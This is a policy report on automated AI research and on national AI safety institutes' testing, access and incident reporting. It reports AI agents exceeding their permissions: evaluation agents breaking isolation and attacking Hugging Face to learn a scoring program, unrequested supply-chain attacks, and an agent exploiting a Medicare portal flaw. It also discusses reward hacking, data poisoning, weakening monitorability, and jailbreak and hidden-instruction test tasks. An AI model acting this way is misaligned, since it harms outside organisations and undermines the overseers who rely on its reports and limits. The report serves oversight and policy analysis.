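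The best objection is that safeguards are improving too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards between two models, although the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It is also unclear how much of the recent rise in hacking ability came from automated AI research rather than more chips or more human researchers. Zero Energy shows that abilities can outpace tests, whatever the cause. Automation would make this worse if it sped up the development of new abilities more than that of tests.

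### Agents can produce more work than people can check

The average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six days of agent work every day. A researcher who did nothing but review would have 80 minutes to check each day of that work, down from 16 hours at the start of 2026.

According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, if agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to delegate the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that slip through could affect later models. For example, an agent might write a scoring program that rewards a model for claiming to have fixed a bug when it hasn't. An AI reviewer might approve the program because the code runs and the scores go up. The next model would then learn to claim success too readily, and might go on to write and review the scoring programs for the model after that.

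Multiple AI reviewers help more when they make different mistakes from one another. Suppose that agents submit 1,000 changes a week, 20 of which contain a serious fault, and that an AI reviewer catches 90% of the faults, so two get through. If a second reviewer also catches 90% and makes unrelated mistakes, only one fault gets through every five weeks. But if both reviewers are copies of the same model, the second may miss exactly what the first missed, in which case two faults would still get through each week.

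Companies also use AI to watch agents while they work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one frontier agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. This works only if the text reflects what the agent is going to do. UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) examines how people oversee AI today, whether those methods could withstand more capable models, and how they might deteriorate. It covers live monitoring and also whether people could work out afterwards, through audits and investigations, what had gone wrong.

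By December, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable had already begun to weaken, according to UK AISI's tests of unreleased models. This is more worrying than a failure of any one monitor, because a company can replace a bad monitor, but a better one won't help much if the agents' behaviour gives it less information.

A sceptic could say that an AI company only needs to check a sample of changes, as factories do with their products. If people carefully read 100 of the 1,000 changes each week in the example above, they would find about five of the 52 faults that the AI reviewers miss in half a year. They wouldn't stop the other 47, but they would learn roughly how often the AI reviewers fail. They would also notice many ordinary faults because the new model would perform worse.

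This works well for common, accidental faults. It works less well for faults that raise a model's scores, such as test answers leaking into the training data. It also works badly for rare but very harmful changes, because a one-in-ten sample will probably miss a change that occurs only once.

### A model can influence its successor

Research agents need many of the permissions of a human employee. They edit training code, prepare data and may handle unreleased models. An agent with aims that its developers never intended could do a great deal of damage with this access. It might alter the examples that teach the next model how to behave, or the program that scores that model. If nobody noticed, the next model could inherit the same aims, and it would probably receive more permissions because it was more capable.

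An outsider could exploit the same access. Someone who slipped harmful examples into a research agent's training data might gain influence over what the agent later built. UK AISI studied such attacks, known as data poisoning, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, and says the results suggest that these attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. An attacker could also break into the company directly. In the Zero Energy test, the models took over the network used for research.

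The best evidence that agents will misuse their access comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep isolated from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's investigation the following month. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

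OpenAI calls the incident a preview of the risks of recursive self-improvement, not a result of it. This seems fair, since the agents were taking a test, not building a new model. METR judged that they attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Agents that do AI research also work towards scores, and they have legitimate access to many more of the company's systems. A company that needed a week to trace an attack by hundreds of agents on another business might take much longer to notice one agent making small changes to a training run.

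Organisations other than OpenAI have also lost control of their agents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also broke into companies from internal environments that were supposedly secure. During a routine UK AISI cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

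UK AISI then tested for this behaviour in simulation. GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in September. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so these rates don't apply to the public version. But AI research relies heavily on shared software, so this behaviour is particularly bad in a research agent.

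None of these incidents involved a model trying to shape its successor, and there is a good argument that this would be hard. A model with unwanted aims would face the same problem as its developers, since nobody knows how to reliably give a new model a particular set of aims. It would also have to keep up its efforts across many separate tasks, while other agents and people worked on the same code. However, a model could do harm without precise control, because weakening a safety test or leaving a security hole is much easier than copying a whole set of values.

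Researchers at AI companies disagree about how dangerous this is, but some are very worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. He adds that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for ensuring that AI far more capable than humans acts as intended. His estimate is a personal judgement unsupported by experiments, and it covers all dangers from AI. His statement about the missing plan is more useful evidence because he is in a good position to know.

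### Governments may see only older models

When companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, governments may have only older ones to judge by. This delay matters more when progress is fast. If a company uses a model for four months before anyone outside can test it, and the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every eight months, the company's best model can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as the best model governments have seen can. The ratio rises to 2 if the length doubles every four months, and to 4 if it doubles every two months. A testing schedule that worked well in 2024 could leave governments badly out of date, even if companies became no more secretive.

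In practice, safety institutes' access to models depends on the company and the model. LBC cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, before OpenAI released it. UK AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but its Zero Energy findings came out about two weeks after the model went on sale, so other organisations learned late how well the model could hack.

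Information about how companies use their models internally is even harder to get. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) calls a report on how OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI a "rare look". At the committee hearing, the MP Liam Byrne also spoke to Burnham about Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment.

Companies have some good reasons to keep models internal. They need time to find faults, and a model that can hack into well-defended networks should not be sold just so that outsiders can study it. A model is also more likely to leak when more people have access to it. These are reasons to restrict access, but a government institute with good security could still be among the few that have it.

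Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model to build its successors would help a little. That is long enough to run existing tests, since even GPT-6 Astra typically needed less than two days to get through Zero Energy. Two weeks is much too short to build a new test if the model passes all the existing ones. Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to Τα Νέα.

### The first to automate could pull ahead

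If a company automates its research before its competitors do, it could use the extra speed to improve its AI agents, which would speed up its research again. If this continued, a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close. The company, or a state that controlled it, would then have a great deal of power over an important technology.

Some people in the industry already describe automation as a competitive advantage. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was behind Google's faster progress, according to HeadTopics' *1カ月半で4モデル投入 Google復活の裏にある「AIがAIを作る」競争優位の正体*, a summary of a Japanese article. Google had released four models in about seven weeks. Kavukcuoglu was probably using the term loosely, since the summary describes AI forming hypotheses, running experiments and making computation more efficient, but doesn't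 claim that people are no longer involved. Frequent releases are poor evidence of faster research, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

Fear of falling behind makes the other risks worse. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls that people there once considered AI-built AI dangerous, but that it became a central goal after Anthropic moved ahead, according to HeadTopics' *耳を疑った……元OpenAI"中の人"が暴露する「AI競争」の裏側 なぜ"危険な技術"の開発やめられない？*. A company in this position has less reason to wait for tests or pay people to review what its agents do. Competition doesn't rule out caution. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports. But Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than he had proposed, and Reuters saw this as a sign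 of investor pressure.

Automation could also concentrate power inside a company. Human researchers can refuse to work on a project or warn the public about it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he publicly accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. If AI agents did most of the research, executives would have fewer employees to persuade.

The main objection is that good ideas spread quickly. Competitors hire each other's staff, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have stayed fairly close to the leaders. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

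Open models were fewer months behind the leading models, but the gap in ability hardly changed because cyber abilities were also improving faster by then. When the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete was doubling every eight months, a gap of about eight months meant that the leading models could complete tasks about twice as long. With a doubling time of five months, a gap of five and a half months still means tasks about twice as long. This rough calculation doesn't show that any company is increasing its lead, but it does show why a shrinking gap in months isn't very reassuring.

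Followers also depend on seeing what the leaders have done. A company that kept its best models and methods internal would be harder to copy, so secrecy could end the copying that is now the main reason the gap between them stays small.

### Safety research can speed up too

AI agents can also work on alignment research, the study of how to make models act as people intend. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, Claude agents working as automated alignment researchers beat two human researchers. They worked on a small version of a problem that people will face if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. If agents can make progress on it so cheaply, a company could afford to work on many such problems at once.

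Faster safety research is probably the best argument for allowing some automation to continue, but safety research may not speed up as much as research that makes models more capable. Suppose that AI can do 80% of the work on capabilities but only 40% of the work on safety, because more of the capabilities work has clear scores. If AI does its share ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 3.6 times for capabilities and 1.6 times for safety, so safety would fall further behind. These percentages are only an illustration, and a company could offset the difference by giving safety research more of its agents and chips. It would be worth measuring whether companies do so.

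If a model has unwanted aims, its developers also can't safely rely on it to find them. UK AISI has started to test whether frontier models would sabotage safety research, and in April 2026 it published an update on its methods. Some safety work needs much less trust in the model, because people can check the result directly. For example, UK AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration errors in the institute's research platform. An engineer can confirm such an error in minutes, regardless of how the model found it.

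Sceptics such as John Thickstun see automated research as a continuation of what developers have done for years. If they are right, companies already have experience with many of these risks, and ordinary practices such as code review and limited permissions should do much to reduce them. But those practices developed when AI suggested code to a programmer who read it. They offer much less protection when a researcher has 80 minutes to check a day of an agent's work, or when the agent can act on other companies' systems before anyone reviews its actions.

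## What can one country's institute see and do alone?

Most national AI institutes see only what AI companies agree to show them. The UK and US institutes have tested many frontier models, but neither has a legal right to access them. The EU's AI Office has had legal powers only since 2 August 2026, and Australia plans to legislate in 2027. Even strong legal powers may not cover internal deployment, where automated AI research happens.

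### What each institute can demand

UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that it had tested over 30 models by April 2026. In 2025 the institute's website listed its budget as £66 million a year. The 2026 Budget set aside another £500 million, but according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, this also has to pay for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

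Companies have turned the institute down before. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at a summit the previous November. A year later an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). That works when a hospital uses AI to read scans, because a health regulator already inspects the hospital. But when a company uses an unreleased model to write training code for the next one, the point of use is inside the company, usually in California, where no British regulator has authority.

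The US institute (CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026) also works by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have since accepted reviews before release, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The institute started small, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, but American companies have more reason to agree to requests from their own government than from a foreign one. The US government has so much leverage over them that it hardly needs a statute to get a model tested. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, then lifted them a few weeks later. OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at around the same time at the government's request, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards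 for advanced AI releases*.

It is hard to tell whether American testing reaches internal deployment, because the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that groups on the left and right have jointly asked for the framework's release. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* called for the American institute to have permanent funding and access to classified computers. OpenAI wanted the institute to evaluate models without the power to approve or block them, and to study progress towards recursive self-improvement. Developers have an obvious interest in an evaluator that can't stop a release. But studying self-improvement properly requires looking at how companies use their models internally, so the proposal implies that the institute's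 work would extend to internal deployment.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, ask for access to their source code, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has said the Office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

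The Act is much less clear about internal deployment. Developers of the riskiest models must assess risks that arise during development, so the Office could probably ask how a model now on sale in Europe contributed to AI research before its release. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that the rules don't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes. A company that never sold its best research model in Europe would have a good argument for refusing to hand it over.

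| Institute | Power to require access | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Only if a company allows it |
| US institute | None in statute, but strong government leverage | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine developers | Probably for models sold in the EU, doubtful for others |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | None yet | Probably, if the planned law covers all stages of development |

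The Network's other members have fewer resources. Japan's institute sits within a government IT agency, and Singapore's is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. France's INESIA coordinates existing bodies, such as the national cybersecurity agency, and has no legal identity of its own. Kenya has no separate institute. South Korea comes closest to having legal power over developers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models above a training-compute threshold, but a ministry enforces them, not the institute. None of these institutes can itself make an American company reveal how it uses an unreleased model for research.

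### Six weeks without Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. It presented the model as its most advanced for life sciences and cybersecurity, two of the main subjects UK AISI tests. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the UK government published when it set up the institute in 2023, argued that only governments could run tests related to national security because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

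In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to get Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that this was the start of a trend, and some suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

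They already had reason to worry, because the June export controls had cut off all foreign nationals from the models, including those employed by American AI companies, after US authorities found a way around the safeguards. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that British lawmakers warned in July that Britain's AI strategy might depend on access to models the country didn't control.

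Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he also wrote that the institute could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

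On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had examined them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that its stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A senior US official gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

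The same official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Perhaps American officials had already finished with Astra or applied the policy unevenly. The request also may not explain Anthropic's decision. Anthropic said at launch that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, which is consistent with a government request but doesn't prove there was one.

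On 12 October, Narayan announced that the UK would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models, and credited close work with the US. He said he was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so the access has held for at least that company.

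About six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement, more than half the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Early access also helps directly with defence. Stan reports that two British pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems. A country that gets a model late has less time to find such weak spots before attackers with similar tools do.

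The dispute was only about tests before release, which come at the end of a model's internal use. The October announcement does not let UK AISI see how Anthropic or OpenAI use their models for research. OpenAI has since offered four private assessors of its own choosing a deeper look, including at source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

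### The agent in the Medicare portal

In the same months, Australia experienced a harm that pre-release tests were unlikely to catch. OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics body and failed. On 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

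The agent found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It used this flaw to take non-public data, read parts of the program files, and create a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The incident was one of several. OpenAI's agents had accessed at least four Australian government sites by September, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

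OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the company formally reported the breach. OpenAI emailed the report on 10 September to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

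Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and Services Australia had not contacted the institute before then. A minister's aide suggested sending the institute some advice early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

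The institute therefore heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the government, and the news then took nine days to reach the institute from elsewhere in the government. A deadline for companies to report incidents would have shortened only the 29 days. The longest delay was in detection, and a company can shorten that delay by monitoring its agents while they work. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now does this, and that it had notified the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of finding another intrusion.

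The delay left a flaw in a government server open for 34 days after OpenAI documented it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after its discovery and now take about 10 hours. If he is even roughly right, 34 days is a very long time to leave a known flaw open.

### What Australia plans to do about it

The government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The most important concern reporting. The review recommended considering mandatory reporting, within a set time, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. It also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's analysis, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).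 The model for these protections is a "limited use" rule, which restricts how the government can use information a company volunteers as evidence against that company. Without such protection, a company that finds evidence of a breach in its logs has a reason not to report it.

Other recommendations cover criminal law, sharing information about AI incidents, and engaging with frontier companies. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that officials will consider an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI model. According to the same report, the agent broke no current law. Police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested that view.

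On the day it accepted the review, the government also announced requirements for frontier AI companies. These will form part of its AI Standards, a broader framework that Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in *AI in Australia's interests*. Companies would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment". A new regulator would enforce the requirements with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, for which the government budgeted A$29.9 million in 2025.

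For automated AI research, the most promising part of the plan is the phrase "all stages". The agent in the Medicare portal was internal, so a rule that applied only to released models would not have covered it. The proposed duties also apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, whereas the EU's apply mainly to models on the European market. A US-only model like Mythos 5.1 might therefore fall under Australia's rules but not the EU's.

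All of this depends on a law that hasn't been drafted yet. The announcement included no bill, start date or definition of a frontier company, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Reporting is the easier part, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told Parliament that they would welcome a law requiring it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2026) describes a plan for companies to notify both the affected organisation and the Signals Directorate. Independent evaluation could be much harder. If the US government again told companies to keep a model from foreign testers and Australian law required access, the companies would probably obey the US government.

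### The case for pooling

The two cases suggest that institutes would do better if they shared more of their work. The UK had the best-funded institute in the world, and it still lost access to an important model when the model's home government had other priorities. Countries with smaller institutes have even less to bargain with. Sharing would let several countries learn from a test that one of them was able to run, though it wouldn't get them a model that Washington wants to withhold. Governments whose markets American companies want could also request access jointly, which would be harder to refuse than a request from the UK alone.

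Expertise is scarce too. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a test that models solved immediately, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If ten institutes each spent five months on similar tests, they could end up with ten obsolete tests. If they divided the work, one institute could test hacking while another tested whether agents sabotage research code. They could also check each other's designs, and an outside engineer might have spotted Zero Energy's misconfigured router. The UK has begun to offer its expertise more widely. It has an agreement with Australia's institute, described in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, and Burnham has promised to open UK AISI's capabilities to other countries.

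I think incidents would be the most persuasive reason for institutes to collaborate, if reports about them spread faster than the agents' effects. In the Medicare case, the problem came from the training environment of an American company, OpenAI, and an Australian agency had to clean it up. Australia's institute could not see inside the company, and the US institute had no duty to warn Australia. A standing arrangement between institutes would at least have given OpenAI a better place to report the problem than an inbox for public tips.

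### Leaks, discretion and delay

Companies and governments have good reasons to limit what they share. A report on how a model broke into a network could help someone else do the same, and details of a training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor. The risk of a leak grows with every institute that holds the information. If each institute had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks were independent, ten institutes would have about an 18% chance of at least one. The least secure institute may also have a much higher chance than 2%.

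This is a strong argument against giving every member the same access, but a weaker one against pooling in general. Institutes can share a testing method without the results, or a result without the steps that led to it. An institute told that a model can take over a research network can warn its government without ever seeing the attack. Testers can also run most tests through the developer's servers, without a copy of the model's weights.

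Secrecy also makes institutes less accountable. Narayan (2026) told Parliament that, for commercial and security reasons, the British government does not say which models UK AISI can access. In September the chair of a parliamentary committee complained that the committee had been trying since July to arrange a meeting with the institute (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Parliament would find it even harder to question a pool of ten institutes. The institutes could reduce this problem by publishing what kinds of tests they share and with whom, even when they keep the findings secret.

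Governments also worry about losing control over their own decisions. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Other governments have quieter versions of this concern. The UK gains influence by knowing things its partners don't, and Australia may want stricter rules than the rest of the Network would accept. But institutes can share evidence while each government still makes its own decisions. Two governments could read the same test result and disagree about whether to allow the model, just as they might disagree about a new drug after reading the same trial. American companies may still object, because evidence that one government ignores can lead another to regulate.

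The objection to pooling that is hardest to answer is that it is slow. Tests go out of date within months, and a joint test needs ten institutes to agree on what to measure, how to measure it and who may see the results. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach Australia's own institute, which suggests that passing information through several governments could also be slow. Institutes can avoid some of this delay by letting two or three members start work and the others join later. Incident warnings need even less agreement because, if someone reads them the same day, they are useful to a government whatever rules it has for AI.

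## What has the international network of institutes achieved so far?

By November 2026, two years after its launch, the Network had run three joint tests of AI models and published two documents on how to evaluate them. The institutes learned a lot from the tests about why competent teams get different results from the same model, but none of the tests dealt with automated AI research.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

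The Network grew out of a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments including the US and China signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. A smaller group issued a statement of intent on AI safety science in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch the Network, with the US as its first chair.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) listed four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member promised to share any particular result.

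The only money announced at the launch was for research on synthetic content (text, images, audio and video made by AI), where the main worries were fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse material. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* puts the total at more than $11 million. The US pledged $3.8 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. Three private funders added $4.25 million. These sums reach $11 million if only one year of the Korean and Australian money is counted. The US money was for AI work in developing countries generally, including synthetic content.

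At the same meeting, the US announced a taskforce to test models for national security risks, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Its members were all American agencies, so the most sensitive American testing stayed outside the Network from the start.

The members also agreed on six aspects of a good risk assessment, listed in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024).

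| Aspect | What assessors should do |
|---|---|
| Actionable | Produce results that lead to proportionate safeguards, for example by comparing the risk with a level of tolerance set in advance |
| Transparent | Publish methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow |
| Comprehensive | Use several methods and consider a wide range of real harms, including the effects of many people adopting a system |
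| Multistakeholder | Involve companies, academics, civil society and experts in the field at risk |
| Iterative | Repeat the assessment during development, before deployment and afterwards |
| Reproducible | Document the work so that an independent evaluator can repeat and check it |

These principles are sensible, but they leave the hardest decisions open. The statement sets no tolerance level for any risk, and each member remains free to assess risks in its own way. Two institutes could follow all six principles and still disagree about whether a model was too dangerous to release.

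### Three joint tests

The Network made more progress on measurement. Its three exercises grew steadily more ambitious.

| | Pilot | Multilingual test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reported | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four anonymised models as agents, two more as judges |
| Subject | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards against harmful requests | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
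| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (hacking) |

In the pilot, three institutes tested the same model on the same school maths problems. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, so the model seemed to make nearly three times as many mistakes in Singapore's test as in the US one. The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the differences to how each scoring program found the answer in the model's text, and to limits on how long the model could reason. A program can mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to find it, and a model that reaches the limit can be cut off before it gives an answer.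 Once these problems were fixed, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

The results of the reading test were harder to reconcile. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, to test whether a model will invent one. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. On a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing words, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. Each team had measured something slightly different, so there was no error to fix.

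If governments had agreed to require stronger safeguards for any model scoring 80 or higher, the same model would have needed them under the American test but not under the other two. A shared capability threshold is therefore of little use unless governments also agree on how much effort evaluators should put into getting a model's best performance.

For the third benchmark, the US institute ran general-knowledge questions in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institutes concluded that native speakers could help design fairer tests.

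The next exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), put this into practice. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. Each institute then had people judge the responses in one to three languages.

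People judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, where at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The researchers were surprised that the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

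Another AI model also judged every response. It disagreed with the human judges more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For example, one user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The tested model advised consulting a lawyer, but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human judge did not.

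Some disagreements came from differences in local standards and laws rather than from the models, so a global test of "harmful" behaviour has to specify whose law applies. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It also found that one prompt, about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, no longer tested anything because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

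The US was not listed as a participant in the multilingual test or the agent test that followed. Korea AISI noted in its slides that the American administration had changed and that the Network had no settled chair between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July. The other members kept testing without a chair, which suggests that the technical staff did not depend much on formal leadership.

### What happened when the institutes tested agents

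The agent test is the closest the Network has come to testing the systems that do AI research. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports it in two parts. In Singapore's part, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction, or were so vague that the agent could easily send private information to the wrong person.

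The better model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. In the conversation-only multilingual test, the best results for some kinds of harm had been around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't establish how much more dangerous agents are than chatbots. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or, on the vague tasks, if it couldn't operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

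AI judges did worse at evaluating agents than chatbots. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that one judge disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average and the other about 28%. The judges were too lenient in most languages. Some agents began a criminal task and then paused to ask for more details, which people counted as a failure but an AI judge sometimes counted as a pass. The agents also occasionally indicated that the situation was artificial. For example, one created a false identity as instructed and then advised using "such simulations responsibly".

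In the other part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office had two open models attempt each of 119 hacking puzzles ten times. The teams then varied the settings one at a time. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The choice of puzzles affected success far more than the models' instructions or tools.

One model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt could have been misleading about more than half of them. Five attempts removed most of the avoidable uncertainty, and another five reduced it only a little further.

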